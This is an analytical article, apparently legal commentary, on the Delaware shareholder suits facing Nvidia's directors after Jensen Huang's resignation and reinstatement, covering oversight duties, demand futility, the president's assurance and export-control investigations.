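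Warren's letter is probably the most useful document the shareholders have, because it reached a named director, went to the committee she considered responsible for the subject, and arrived five months before the scandal. She also listed other warnings. In March 2026 the Justice Department had charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send about $510 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Reports in May suggested that chips had reached the Chinese company Alibaba through a firm in Thailand. In a March letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, she and Senator Jim Banks had also told the Commerce Department that Nvidia's monitoring "may be grossly inadequate".

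But Warren's letter was about chips and did not mention Alice Huang. She quoted Culper's estimate that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026. The letter can support a claim that the audit committee chair knew of a diversion risk, but it does little to show that anyone on the board knew about the relationship. One director's knowledge also does not automatically count against the others.

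The clearest warning about the relationship came on October 29, 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence believed Alice Huang was a Chinese asset. According to Sonnenfeld and Tian, a company spokesperson replied that the diversion claims had been debunked and that the relationship was not unusual. Ten days later, Huang admitted infidelity and the board announced its investigation. Schnipper says American officials had reached their conclusion about Alice Huang more than a year earlier, but the directors could not have ignored a finding that the government had not disclosed. Even on November 12, according to Attorney General Todd Blanche, officials at the Justice Department had not yet determined who she was.

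According to Bot Mutiny, Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company on August 30, 2025. If so, she left almost six weeks before the Times first wrote about Megaspeed. By then, there may have been no relationship with a serving executive of a customer, which would explain why the directors were never told of one. The shareholders would have to argue that the earlier relationship still mattered, a reasonable argument if Megaspeed bought most of its chips while she was there.

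### What the directors did in response

The directors' best defense on the chips is that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, four months before the Times article. It is hard to argue that Nvidia ignored the risk of smuggling when it cut off a customer worth billions, and a judge might dismiss the ignored-warnings claim for that reason alone.

The directors' exposure depends on whether management told them about the list. If it did, they can say that they received a warning and approved a serious response, but they would have to explain why they let the company tell the public that it had no evidence of diversion without mentioning the ban. If it did not, they can hardly have ignored a warning, but shareholders could argue that the board's reporting system was inadequate because the company could drop its largest customer in Southeast Asia without informing the board.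 Marchand would then be a strong precedent against the directors.

The compliance team's review raises the same issue. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and outside experts, even if a report turns out to be wrong. The protection applies only if the directors received and considered the report. Sonnenfeld and Tian ask who conducted the review, whether they reported to independent directors or to management, and whether the board ever discussed Megaspeed. Rizzo mentions only the compliance team. Under Marchand, a review that stayed within management would be weak evidence of the board's own effort.

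A claim based only on the lack of an oversight system looks harder to sustain, though, because Nvidia had an audit committee whose authority, in Warren's reading, clearly covered export compliance. Boeing had an audit committee too, but the judge found that it had not dealt with aircraft safety. Nvidia's shareholders will need to show that its committee likewise did not deal with chip export compliance. Nvidia told investors in its February 2026 annual report that breaking trade rules could bring fines and criminal sanctions, so the directors can't easily argue that the subject was minor.

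On November 17, after the November 11 suit and a day before Schnipper's, Nvidia announced a separate board committee on national security and export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are members. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hear directly from the security and trade compliance teams, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Creates a Dedicated Board Committee for Export Control Risk* (2026). Harvey Jones, the board's chair, spoke of "both a responsibility and an opportunity" to help with security problems, quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Gives Its Board a New Role in Security and Export Control* (2026).

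Shareholders will ask why Nvidia did not have such a committee a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St. wrote that the subject had previously been "a diffuse management responsibility", which is close to what the court criticised at Blue Bell. That is the outlet's wording, and Nvidia has not admitted it. *Nvidia clamps down on export rules* (Prickett, 2026) links the committee to the questions about Huang and export compliance. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove an earlier fault, because that would discourage companies from making improvements.

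### A chief executive's private life

The directors have a stronger defence on the relationships themselves. In 2003 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that the directors of Martha Stewart's media company should have monitored her personal share dealings, which had drawn a federal investigation. The company depended on Stewart's reputation even more than Nvidia depends on Huang's, but the judge still thought it neither legitimate nor feasible to make a board monitor its chief executive's personal affairs.

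The Delaware Court of Chancery treated workplace conduct differently in two 2023 rulings about McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that the company had tolerated sexual harassment for years. In the first ruling, in January, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers have a duty of oversight, as directors do, but that an officer's duty covers only the part of the business they run. He let the claim proceed against David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored signs of harassment and harassed employees himself.

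In March, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. He accepted that they had received warnings about harassment by the end of 2018, but they had responded with new policies, training and outside consultants. A board that responds in good faith is not liable even if its response falls short. He also refused to second-guess the terms on which the board had dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2019 over a relationship with an employee. McDonald's later discovered that Easterbrook had hidden other relationships, sued him and recovered cash and shares worth $105 million.

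Nvidia's directors can describe their own response in much the same way. Schnipper himself says that Huang told the board about the relationship with Alice Huang on November 8. The directors announced an investigation that day, hired Wachtell on November 10 and accepted Huang's resignation on November 11. Schnipper objects that Huang stayed in charge in the meantime, while the board said it had no reason to believe that national security was at risk. Three days is a short time in which to show bad faith. (The decision to rehire Huang is harder to defend as part of a firm response, but both suits predate it.)

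Nothing public shows that the directors knew about Huang's relationships with employees before November. Nvidia had rules requiring senior managers to report such relationships, and it says people broke them. The shareholders therefore can't point to a warning that the directors ignored or an obvious gap in the system. They might do better suing an officer. Under the January ruling on McDonald's, a head of human resources or a senior lawyer who knew of a serious breach and kept it from the board could be liable, although anyone Huang misled would have a good defense.

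### Demand futility and exculpation

Before a judge considers any of this, the shareholders have to show that it would have been futile to ask the board to sue, which a derivative plaintiff normally must do first.

Since 2021 Delaware courts have gone through the board one director at a time and asked three questions:

- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
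- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the directors, the shareholder may proceed without first asking the board to sue. Otherwise the judge dismisses the suit, even if the claim against the chief executive is strong.

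The question about liability depends on exculpation, a charter protection against damages for carelessness that section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law allows. A director with that protection who was only careless faces no substantial likelihood of liability and can fairly decide whether the company should sue. A shareholder therefore needs facts suggesting disloyalty or bad faith by half the board before getting any internal emails through the lawsuit. In June 2026 a federal judge in Delaware dismissed a derivative suit because the shareholder had no claim that fell outside exculpation, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Derivative Action For Failure To Plead Demand Futility* (2026).

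The shareholder who sued on November 11 included the alleged insider trades because a director who profited by selling shares on inside information received a personal benefit, which no charter excuses. If the $2 billion came mainly from Huang and one or two others, the allegation would not help much, because the shareholder must show that half the board has a conflict.

The shareholders may also argue that the directors are too close to Huang to judge him. Jones has served alongside him since 1993, and Sonnenfeld and Tian's headline accuses the board of "idolatry". Martha Stewart's case weakens this argument too, because the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2004 that friendship and a shared social circle did not make her directors unable to consider a suit against her. Courts have since given weight to very close friendships and valuable business ties, but the shareholder has to describe them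 in detail, and admiration for a successful founder is unlikely to be enough.

Courts look at the board as it stood when the shareholder sued. The shareholders must show that at least half of those directors could not judge the claim impartially, and Huang would count towards that half because the claim is against him. The board accepted his resignation with immediate effect on November 11, the same day a shareholder filed the earlier suit, so whether he counts in that suit may depend on the time of filing. He does not count in Schnipper's suit because he was not a director when Schnipper sued on November 18.

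Even a shareholder who clears these hurdles may wait for years. Judges often put derivative suits on hold until a related class action ends, partly because a company can't easily accuse its leaders of deception in one case while denying it in the other. Newell, writing for an insurance broker in *AI, IP Litigation and the New Frontier of D&O Risk*, says that derivative claims are harder to win than to bring, but that strong ones can lead to settlements of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The insurance that Claims Journal described, which covers Nvidia's leaders but not the company, would probably pay for such a settlement.

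### Getting the board's minutes

The shareholders could learn much of what they need from the minutes of Nvidia's board and audit committee. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The shareholder must show a "credible basis" for suspicion, which takes some evidence but much less than winning a lawsuit. In the Blue Bell case, shareholders used the minutes to show that the directors had never discussed the contamination.

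Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. The amended law lists the records a shareholder may see, including board and committee minutes, material the directors received in connection with their decisions, and directors' and officers' independence questionnaires. The list generally excludes emails and text messages. To get other records, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential.

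Judges have only begun to apply these limits. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) describes a December 8, 2025 ruling in which a magistrate decided which records a shareholder could get to value a company. Two weeks later, in Moran v. Unation, the Court of Chancery discussed the added burden on shareholders who want records outside the list, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records*. Moran is a weak precedent because the company never appeared in court and lost by default, as A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) points out.

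The records on the new list may be enough for a Caremark claim against Nvidia's directors. If the minutes from October 2025 to October 2026 record no discussion of Megaspeed, shareholders can ask a judge to infer that none took place. If they record a presentation on the "no sell" list and questions from directors, the claim will probably fail. The minutes are less likely to show what Huang told colleagues in private.

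On March 25, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two that judges may consider news reports that appear after a shareholder has asked for records, and that reputable reports relying on confidential sources may count as evidence, according to Hoodline (2026). The ruling helps shareholders whose suspicions come from the press. Most of what the public knows about Huang and Alice Huang comes from reputable reports that rely on confidential sources.

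Nvidia has resisted such requests before. After Nvidia's cryptocurrency losses of 2018, the Court of Chancery ordered the company to give records to a group of shareholders. Nvidia appealed, and in 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld part of the order and sent the case back (*NVIDIA Corporation v. City of Westland Police and Fire Retirement System*, majority opinion by Justice Montgomery-Reeves). Shareholders filed their derivative suit in Delaware over the cryptocurrency sales in November 2023, five years after the share price fell (Montgomery, 2023, *NVIDIA Board, Officers Sued In Del. Over Crypto GPU Crunch*). That suit, too, accused directors and officers of insider trading.

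*Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that two other shareholders sued in January 2026 for records of Nvidia's agreement to pay the US government a share of its chip sales to China. A Delaware suit over Huang would probably also begin with a slow effort to get company records. The shareholder who sued on November 11, three days after Huang's apology, did not have time to get them first.

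### Export controls as the larger risk

LaCroix thinks the trouble at Nvidia ultimately comes from US export controls on its chips and China's efforts to get around them, and that the attention to Huang's private life misses this. He also thinks boards should expect more lawsuits of this kind.

The D&O Diary's blog post *Geopolitics, Export Controls, and D&O Risk* (March 2026) lists many earlier lawsuits over export controls and sanctions, going back to 2015, when investors sued a software firm that had reported possible illegal sales to Iran. In 2020, investors sued a chip company under investigation over its dealings with Huawei. JPMorgan's directors faced a derivative suit after the bank paid $88.3 million to settle sanctions allegations. Super Micro's shares fell by more than 33% on news of the smuggling charges in March 2026, and investors sued within a week.

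Pension funds then sued Super Micro's leaders too, in a case that closely resembles the one against Nvidia's board. *Super Micro's AI Smuggling Scandal Spurs Pension Fund Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the funds accuse a board full of loyalists of overlooking a "staggering" series of red flags while insiders profited from illegal share sales. The big difference is that prosecutors have charged Super Micro's co-founder with a crime but have not charged Huang or any other Nvidia director.

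LaCroix's newest example is a derivative suit that a shareholder filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery in October 2026 against the board of Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. The shareholder alleges that the directors failed in their duty to oversee export controls over a key product. In February the company had agreed to pay the Commerce Department $252.5 million over shipments to China between November 2020 and July 2022. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of how the rules applied. The shipments included equipment sent through the company's Korean subsidiary to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker under US trade restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the export rules, valued that equipment at about $126 million, half the settlement amount.

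The Applied Materials shareholder has two advantages over Nvidia's. Applied Materials' own subsidiary shipped the equipment, and the company has already paid. Nvidia legally sold its chips to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, so any breach would depend on what Megaspeed did with them and what Nvidia knew. Under official guidance quoted in Warren's letter, a company that proceeds despite an unexplained red flag risks having "knowledge" of the violation. Sales before June 2025 could therefore still cause trouble for Nvidia if investigators find that chips reached China.

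The payment matters because a derivative suit recovers the company's losses, not its shareholders'. The fall in Nvidia's market value cost shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars but took no money from Nvidia itself. So far, Nvidia's own losses are mainly legal and investigation costs. A large export penalty would give shareholders a clear sum to claim from the directors on its behalf, whereas Huang's relationships alone probably would not.

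LaCroix is therefore probably right about which claims involve the most money, but he may underrate the personal conduct as evidence. Boards are entitled to trust a compliance review, and Nvidia's directors would normally have had little reason to doubt one about a single customer. Any director who knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that the chief executive had been involved with one of that customer's executives would find it much harder to explain why the board left the review to his subordinates.

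## How the rehiring and Trump's assurance affect the directors' defence

Huang's return does little to help the directors against shareholder claims about what they did before he resigned. The vote to rehire him is probably safe, because Delaware judges seldom overrule a board on who should run the company. The main new risk is that he breaks company rules again. The directors took him back after saying publicly that his conduct fell short of those rules, so they would find it hard to plead ignorance.

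### What Trump and Nvidia said about national security

On Sunday, November 22, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. On Monday he welcomed the board's decision to do so. Citing the attorney general, he said officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law and saw no danger to national security in his return. He also told Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

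Trump told CNBC the same day that the directors "did ask for assurance on the national security threat" and that "we gave him assurance at least with everything we know", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security*, instead has "gave them assurances". The directors would prefer "them", since they need to show that the assurance reached the board.

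Nvidia said only that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident, based on that input, that Huang's reinstatement "poses no national security risk". It did not mention unlawful conduct. Mollman points out in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the company also did not say which officials had given the assurances or what information supported them.

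According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026), the New York Times reported that Vice President JD Vance spoke privately with Huang over the weekend and worked to secure two assurances the board needed: that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security, and that he was not facing criminal charges. If the report is right, the directors asked specific questions before they voted, which counts in their favour.

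Trump also said that an investigation had "exonerated" Huang, according to *Trump Addresses Jensen Huang National Security Concerns Says Investigation 'Exonerated' Him* (Bolt, 2026). The Justice Department has not backed him up and would not say whether it had investigated Huang at all, according to *Trump Says Jensen Huang Was Exonerated, but DOJ Won't Say* (Clark, 2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche snapped at reporters who pressed him about the claim on November 24, according to *'You're mocking me!' Todd Blanche panics after blindside from Trump contradiction* (Raw Story, 2026). Television interviewers were still asking him about it on December 6, according to *Blanche scrambles to explain Trump's 'exonerated' line with a technicality* (Burris, 2026). The directors would be unwise to rely on the word "exonerated", because having no evidence against Huang is a much weaker finding than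 clearing him, especially if nobody has investigated him.

### What the assurance is worth in court

Legal experts told Hals that Trump's statement could strengthen the directors' defence. Its main use would be as evidence of good faith. A shareholder who wants damages from the directors has to prove disloyalty or bad faith, so the directors don't have to prove that Huang is harmless. Asking the government about a security risk before acting suggests that the board was trying to do its job. The government was also the sensible place to ask, because American intelligence agencies may know things about Alice Huang that no law firm could find out.

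Trump's assurance could help the directors even if it turns out to be wrong, because their defence depends on what they heard before the vote and whether they honestly believed it. The board voted late on Sunday night, a person familiar with the matter told the news site Semafor, so Trump's remarks to CNBC on Monday are useful only as a clue to what he or his officials had said earlier.

A plaintiff would also question how much weight the directors should have given Trump's assurance when he so badly wanted Huang back. Trump had presented Huang with the National Medal of Science on October 8. According to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, his officials spent the weekend before the announcement strategising about Huang's return and said Trump had pushed for it over economic concerns. He also limited the assurance to what the government knew, while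 the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed. These are good reasons for caution, but they fall well short of showing bad faith, which would require evidence that the directors knew the assurance was hollow or deliberately avoided finding out.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, goes further than the experts in the Reuters analysis. She told Rogelberg that the reinstatement became inevitable once it was clear that the board "was no longer going to be legally vulnerable". This is a plausible account of the directors' thinking, but it is too strong as a statement of law unless she meant only the risk of federal action over national security. Rogelberg's article suggests that Trump was referring to a guarantee that the board would be exempt from liability, but the words it quotes don't amount to such a guarantee.

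No president's assurance can bind the judges who decide whether directors breached their duties. Even a pardon would cover only federal offences. It would not stop private lawsuits or a state prosecution, and California's attorney general has already opened an investigation. Trump's assurance also does not bind the next administration. Most federal crimes have a five-year time limit, so prosecutors who take office in January 2029 could still bring charges over conduct in 2025.

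The assurance also has little bearing on whether Nvidia misled investors about Megaspeed in October 2025, because it concerns whether Huang poses a risk now. Bank of America's shareholders made a similar point in court after the financial crisis. In December 2008 the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, warned the bank's chief executive that regulators could remove him and the board if the bank abandoned its purchase of Merrill Lynch, whose losses were mounting. The bank completed the deal, and investors sued over what it had failed to tell them about those losses before they voted. It agreed to pay $2.43 billion in 2012. Government pressure may have explained why the directors went ahead, but it could not explain why the bank had not told investors more before the vote.

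### Whether a president counts as an adviser

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers advice from outsiders if the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's professional or expert competence, and if the company, or someone acting on its behalf, selected the adviser with reasonable care.

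Trump clearly fails the selection test because Nvidia did not choose him to advise the board. According to Semafor, he dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. Vance and the attorney general fail for the same reason, as would an intelligence official, however expert.

The directors may still be able to argue that they relied on others in good faith. If Nvidia's general counsel or the independent committee gathered the officials' statements and presented them to the board, the directors could say they relied on an officer or a committee. If Wachtell examined the assurance and advised the board that it could accept it, the directors relied on lawyers the company had picked. Nvidia has not said that either happened. It announced that the new national security committee "is engaging" lawyers with experience in the field, which suggests that the committee had not yet hired them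 when the board voted.

Directors who cite their lawyers' advice in their defence usually have to let the other side read it, including any parts that urged them to wait.

If section 141(e) does not apply, the directors lose a complete defence, but they can still use Trump's assurance as evidence that they acted in good faith.

### Claims about the period before Huang resigned

The two derivative suits already filed concern the directors' conduct while Huang was still in charge. Officials' statements to the board in late November 2026 cannot show what the directors did in 2025.

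The directors may still benefit indirectly if the government really has no evidence that Huang broke the law, because shareholders would then be less likely to have a large federal penalty to claim from the directors. The directors can also point out that they acted quickly when the scandal broke. Lipton told Rogelberg that if the board had not pushed Huang to resign, shareholders could have held the directors liable for failing to oversee him or for acquiescing in securities fraud.

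The rehiring weakens that last argument, because a board that accepts a chief executive's resignation over his conduct and takes him back 12 days later has responded less firmly than it first appeared. The shareholders may also argue that the vote shows the directors were never independent of Huang and could hardly have decided impartially whether to sue him. But judges assess a board's independence as of the day the shareholder sued, and both suits were filed before the vote. The directors could also reply that they gave way to the president and the stock market rather than to Huang.

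A shareholder who wants to sue over the rehiring itself would have to show separately that asking the board to bring that claim would be futile. Huang would count as one of the directors for that purpose, since he is back on the board.

### The business judgment rule and the vote to rehire

Unless a shareholder rebuts the business judgment rule by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence, the judge will ask only whether the vote had some rational business purpose. Bringing back the founder after the shares had fallen by a third easily meets that standard.

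Courts give boards wide discretion in choosing executives, and falling short of good practice is not enough to make a director liable. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him after 14 months with a package worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued, and the case went to trial. The judge harshly criticised how some of Disney's leaders had behaved but held that they had not breached their duties, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2006.

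Nvidia's critics have three facts to work with: the speed of the reversal, the pressure from outside and the unfinished inquiry.

The reversal is less damaging than it looks. The board voted to reinstate Huang five days after its chair said it did not intend to. Linda Ford, who runs the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, said in Kahn (2026), *Incompetent or pragmatic?*, that "boards can change their minds, but shareholders will want to understand what changed". The directors can answer that they had obtained the government's assurance, held a series of meetings with Huang and watched the shares drop. They had also lost a leading candidate to replace him, Arm's chief executive Rene Haas, who signed a new contract with the company, according to Stanciuc.

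The directors will have more trouble explaining why they now believe Huang. According to a Wired report cited by Newsroom America, he had denied to the board that there was anything improper about his relationship with Alice Huang. The board says the meetings convinced it of his candor. A plaintiff would want to know what he told the directors, whether they checked any of it, and whether he explained his earlier denial.

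In Delaware's best-known case on hasty decisions, the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale in 1980 after a meeting of about two hours, without having read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1985 that they had been grossly negligent. Nvidia's directors had days to decide, and they knew Huang and the company far better than most boards know a proposed deal. The comparison favours them unless the meetings with Huang turn out to have been perfunctory.

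A shareholder could argue that Nvidia's directors gave in to outside pressure and handed their job to the president. *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026) opens with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the board of directors manages a company or directs its management. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do" (quoted in The Business Times, *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*, 2026).

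Directors may take a president's wishes into account if ignoring them could hurt the company, and few companies depend as heavily as Nvidia on Washington's permission to sell abroad. They breach their duty if they stop exercising their own judgment. Trump's boast is weak evidence that they did, because he had good reason to exaggerate his part. Semafor had reported on November 17 that some directors were pushing to bring Huang back, which suggests that part of the board wanted him for its own reasons. Minutes showing that Trump called and the board voted without questioning him would hurt the directors more.

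Plaintiffs could also use Lipton's explanation of the vote. If the directors removed Huang because they feared being sued, and took him back once that fear had passed, they may have been protecting themselves instead of Nvidia. But every director of a company in trouble runs some risk of a lawsuit, and Delaware courts treat that risk as a conflict only when the director faces a substantial likelihood of liability. Nobody has shown that about Nvidia's directors.

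The unfinished inquiry is the strongest of the three arguments against the directors' defence. Directors must consider the important information reasonably available to them, yet the board voted before Wachtell had finished investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The board also did not consult the company's senior managers and told them only at the last minute, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026). Those managers included the people Huang had reportedly misled.

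The directors can answer that waiting was expensive and that the inquiry might take months. That answer will be more convincing if they asked Wachtell for an interim report. The vote was unanimous, so it presumably included the independent committee's members, who knew whatever the investigators had found by then. Those members must now oversee an investigation of a man whose candor they have already endorsed. A harsh report would reflect badly on their vote, so readers may distrust a mild one.

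Even if a shareholder proved gross negligence, Nvidia's directors would probably pay no damages if the company's charter has the usual clause protecting them from liability for carelessness. The shareholder would also have trouble identifying a loss, because the rehiring has had little measurable cost to Nvidia so far.

### The argument over whether the board was right

Most of the governance experts reporters called on November 23 condemned the decision. Charles Elson, formerly of the University of Delaware, told Bomey that it showed "a total lack of backbone" and asked whether anyone could rely on Huang's statements again after Huang hid the affair from the board. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, asked what constraints the board could now put on Huang's behaviour. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*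 cites a prominent expert who saw a "lack of courage". Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Yale professor who had warned of oversight claims before Huang resigned, called on the whole board to resign. *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian, 2026) reports that he has never seen a weaker board in five decades of studying them.

Jesse Fried, who teaches corporate governance at Harvard, has made the fullest case for the directors in *Harvard Law professor: Nvidia's board was right to bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). He starts from the premise that directors are supposed to serve stockholders. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value between the eve of the October 29 report on Alice Huang and Jensen Huang's departure, and regained nearly as much the day it announced his return. Fried thinks it would make little sense to destroy that much value because a chief executive had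 consensual affairs and tried to hide them.

Fried therefore doubts that the affairs were the real reason for Huang's departure. He argues that the directors more likely feared that keeping Huang would lead Washington to pursue the company, its executives and perhaps the directors themselves for damaging national security. When Trump removed that fear, they reversed their decision, which Fried considers a sensible response to changed facts. He thinks they did the right thing even if they gave in to pressure. He thinks the internal investigation will probably end in a pay cut and a reprimand, which would hold Huang accountable without punishing shareholders.

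This is a good answer to the charge that the reversal was irrational, but it could give investors a different complaint. If the directors were mainly worried about government action over national security, as Fried believes, investors could say that the chair left out the most important reason when he attributed the resignation to Huang's personal behaviour. A consistent account of both decisions would help the directors.

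Fried also treats the policy breaches too lightly. He writes that company policies exist to protect stockholders, so enforcing them at stockholders' expense would be perverse. But rules that require managers to disclose relationships protect stockholders by helping the company see where its managers' loyalties might be divided. Nvidia counts the unreported relationships among its material weaknesses.

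The critics and Fried disagree partly because they measure different things. Patel (2026), in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job*, complains that the shares soared although nothing about the company's prospects had changed. Patel runs SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, and says the board set aside its basic fiduciary obligations. Fried is more persuasive on the share price, since who runs Nvidia is surely part of its prospects. But a judge would look at whether the directors asked the right questions before they voted, which a rise in the share price doesn't show. The critics' complaints about backbone and courage would not win a lawsuit. On the evidence so far, the rehiring was lawful, and the critics' best point is about what happens next.

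The law also limits what directors may do to increase shareholder value. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations and a mine where an explosion had killed 29 people, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors may keep a valuable chief executive who has had affairs, but they may not knowingly let one break export law, however much that would raise the share price.

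### Overseeing Huang from now on

Before November 2026 the directors could say that nobody had told them about Huang's relationships. They can't use that defence for anything he does after his reinstatement, because they now know that he concealed matters from colleagues, that he fell short of the company's standards and that federal investigators are looking at one of his former customers. In a Caremark claim about his second term, these facts would count as warnings the directors already had.

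After the rehiring, a court would therefore expect the directors to pay closer attention in practice, even though the legal test is the same. Suppose a compliance officer reports that Huang has met privately with a customer in Southeast Asia and left the meeting out of his records. If Nvidia's directors left that to the general counsel, as another company's board reasonably might, they would have to explain why they trusted the same arrangement that had failed before.

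Nvidia has taken some useful steps. It has kept Jones as chair, set up the national security committee, and begun looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to the board's nominating and governance committee. That reporting line matters because Huang reportedly misled the general counsel, and a compliance chief who answered to Huang would have trouble investigating him.

These steps make it harder to argue that the board has no system for learning about risks. They also make it easier to prove that directors ignored a warning, because the national security committee's minutes will show what it learned and when. Directors who read a troubling report and do nothing would be worse off than directors who never received one.

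Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks the directors could keep Huang on a "shorter leash", according to The New Indian Express' *Questions linger after Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026). That would be their best protection. But as Jaworski says, Huang now knows what happened the last time they let him go. This makes a threat to dismiss him less believable than it was in October, so the directors will need checks that don't depend on it, such as limiting his contact with certain customers and having outsiders monitor large export sales.

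### If new evidence emerges in 2027

Suppose that in May 2027 a newspaper publishes messages in which Jensen Huang gave Alice Huang confidential details of Nvidia's chip supplies in 2025. The shares fall, and a shareholder asks a Delaware court for the minutes of the November 22, 2026 meeting. The shareholder then sues the directors, accusing them of rehiring a man they should have known was a danger.

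The judge would consider what the directors knew when they voted, so the outcome would depend on who had the messages, or knew of them, by then.

| Who knew in November 2026 | Likely position of the directors |
| --- | --- |
| Only Huang and Alice Huang | Strong, because they asked Huang and the government and had no sign of the messages |
| Government officials, who did not tell the board | Still strong, unless something had given the directors reason to think officials were holding back |
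| The investigators, who had not yet reported it | Mixed. The directors were probably not disloyal, but they would have to explain why they did not ask for an interim report |
| The directors themselves | Weak. Knowingly reinstating someone who had leaked secrets could amount to bad faith |

In most of these cases, the directors' defence would depend on the written record. They would want minutes showing which officials had spoken to them, which agencies those officials had consulted, what Huang had said about his contacts with Alice Huang, and why the board could not wait for Wachtell. If the record showed only a phone call from the president and a unanimous vote, they would have to rely on their memories. The White House might not back them up. Talley notes that Trump is known to turn on people he no longer considers friends, and officials could then say that they had promised nothing or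 had attached conditions.

The shareholder would also have to separate the harm done by the rehiring from harm that had already happened. If the leak took place in 2025, a government penalty for it would have come whether or not Huang returned. The directors could be responsible only for harm caused by his return, such as further leaks, extra legal costs or a licence that officials refused because he was in charge.

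People who bought the shares in the rally on November 23 might also have a claim. They paid a price that reflected Nvidia's statement that Huang was candid and posed no security risk. Both claims were opinions, and investors can sue over an opinion if the speaker did not believe it or misled them by leaving out facts about its basis. Nvidia did disclose that its confidence on security was based on what the government had told it, which would help its defence. It cited only the meetings as the basis for its view of Huang's candor. If the directors had known he was still hiding something, the statement about his candor could be the most damaging in the announcement.

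The directors' actions after the messages appeared would matter as much as the vote. If they suspended Huang's access to sensitive information, gave the messages to the board's investigators and informed the authorities within days, they would have a good defence to a new oversight claim, even if they later decided to keep him. Waiting to see how the shares moved or how the president reacted would leave them without a good defence.

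Any claim against the directors over the rehiring belongs to Nvidia, so a new board could decide to sue the old one. All of Nvidia's directors stand for election every year, and Lloyd Blankfein, the former head of Goldman Sachs, predicts that the current board may not last much longer.

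## The government investigations and the board's own inquiry

The SEC, the FBI, the Justice and Commerce Departments, California's attorney general and several congressional committees are looking into Nvidia or its customers. None of the agencies had announced charges against Nvidia or Huang by December 6, 2026. The inquiry Wachtell is conducting for Nvidia's independent directors cannot punish anyone outside the company, but Nvidia has already withdrawn some of its assurances to investors because of the matters under review.

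| Investigator | What Nvidia could face | What individuals could face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC | Civil penalties and orders to repair its controls | Civil penalties and bans on running listed companies |
| FBI and Justice Department | Criminal fines, often through a settlement | Prison, if prosecutors prove a wilful violation |
| Commerce Department | Civil penalties and loss of export rights | The same, for anyone who took part |
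| California's attorney general | Civil penalties and repayments to investors | The same |
| Congress | Subpoenas, publicity and tighter export laws | Contempt proceedings, or a referral to prosecutors for lying |
| The independent directors | New controls and corrected disclosures | Loss of pay, or dismissal |

### The SEC's accounting and disclosure probe

The SEC's investigation is confidential, and the public accounts of it come from the press. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the New York Times reported on November 21 that the investigation was at an early stage, and it could end without charges. Rogelberg says it reportedly focuses on accounting irregularities and poor disclosure of questionable chip sales in Asia. The accounting issues were still unclear when Tangermann (2026) wrote *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia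 for “Accounting Issues”*. He quotes Elon Musk, who said many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". An auditor would struggle to check such commitments, though nobody has reported that the SEC is examining them.

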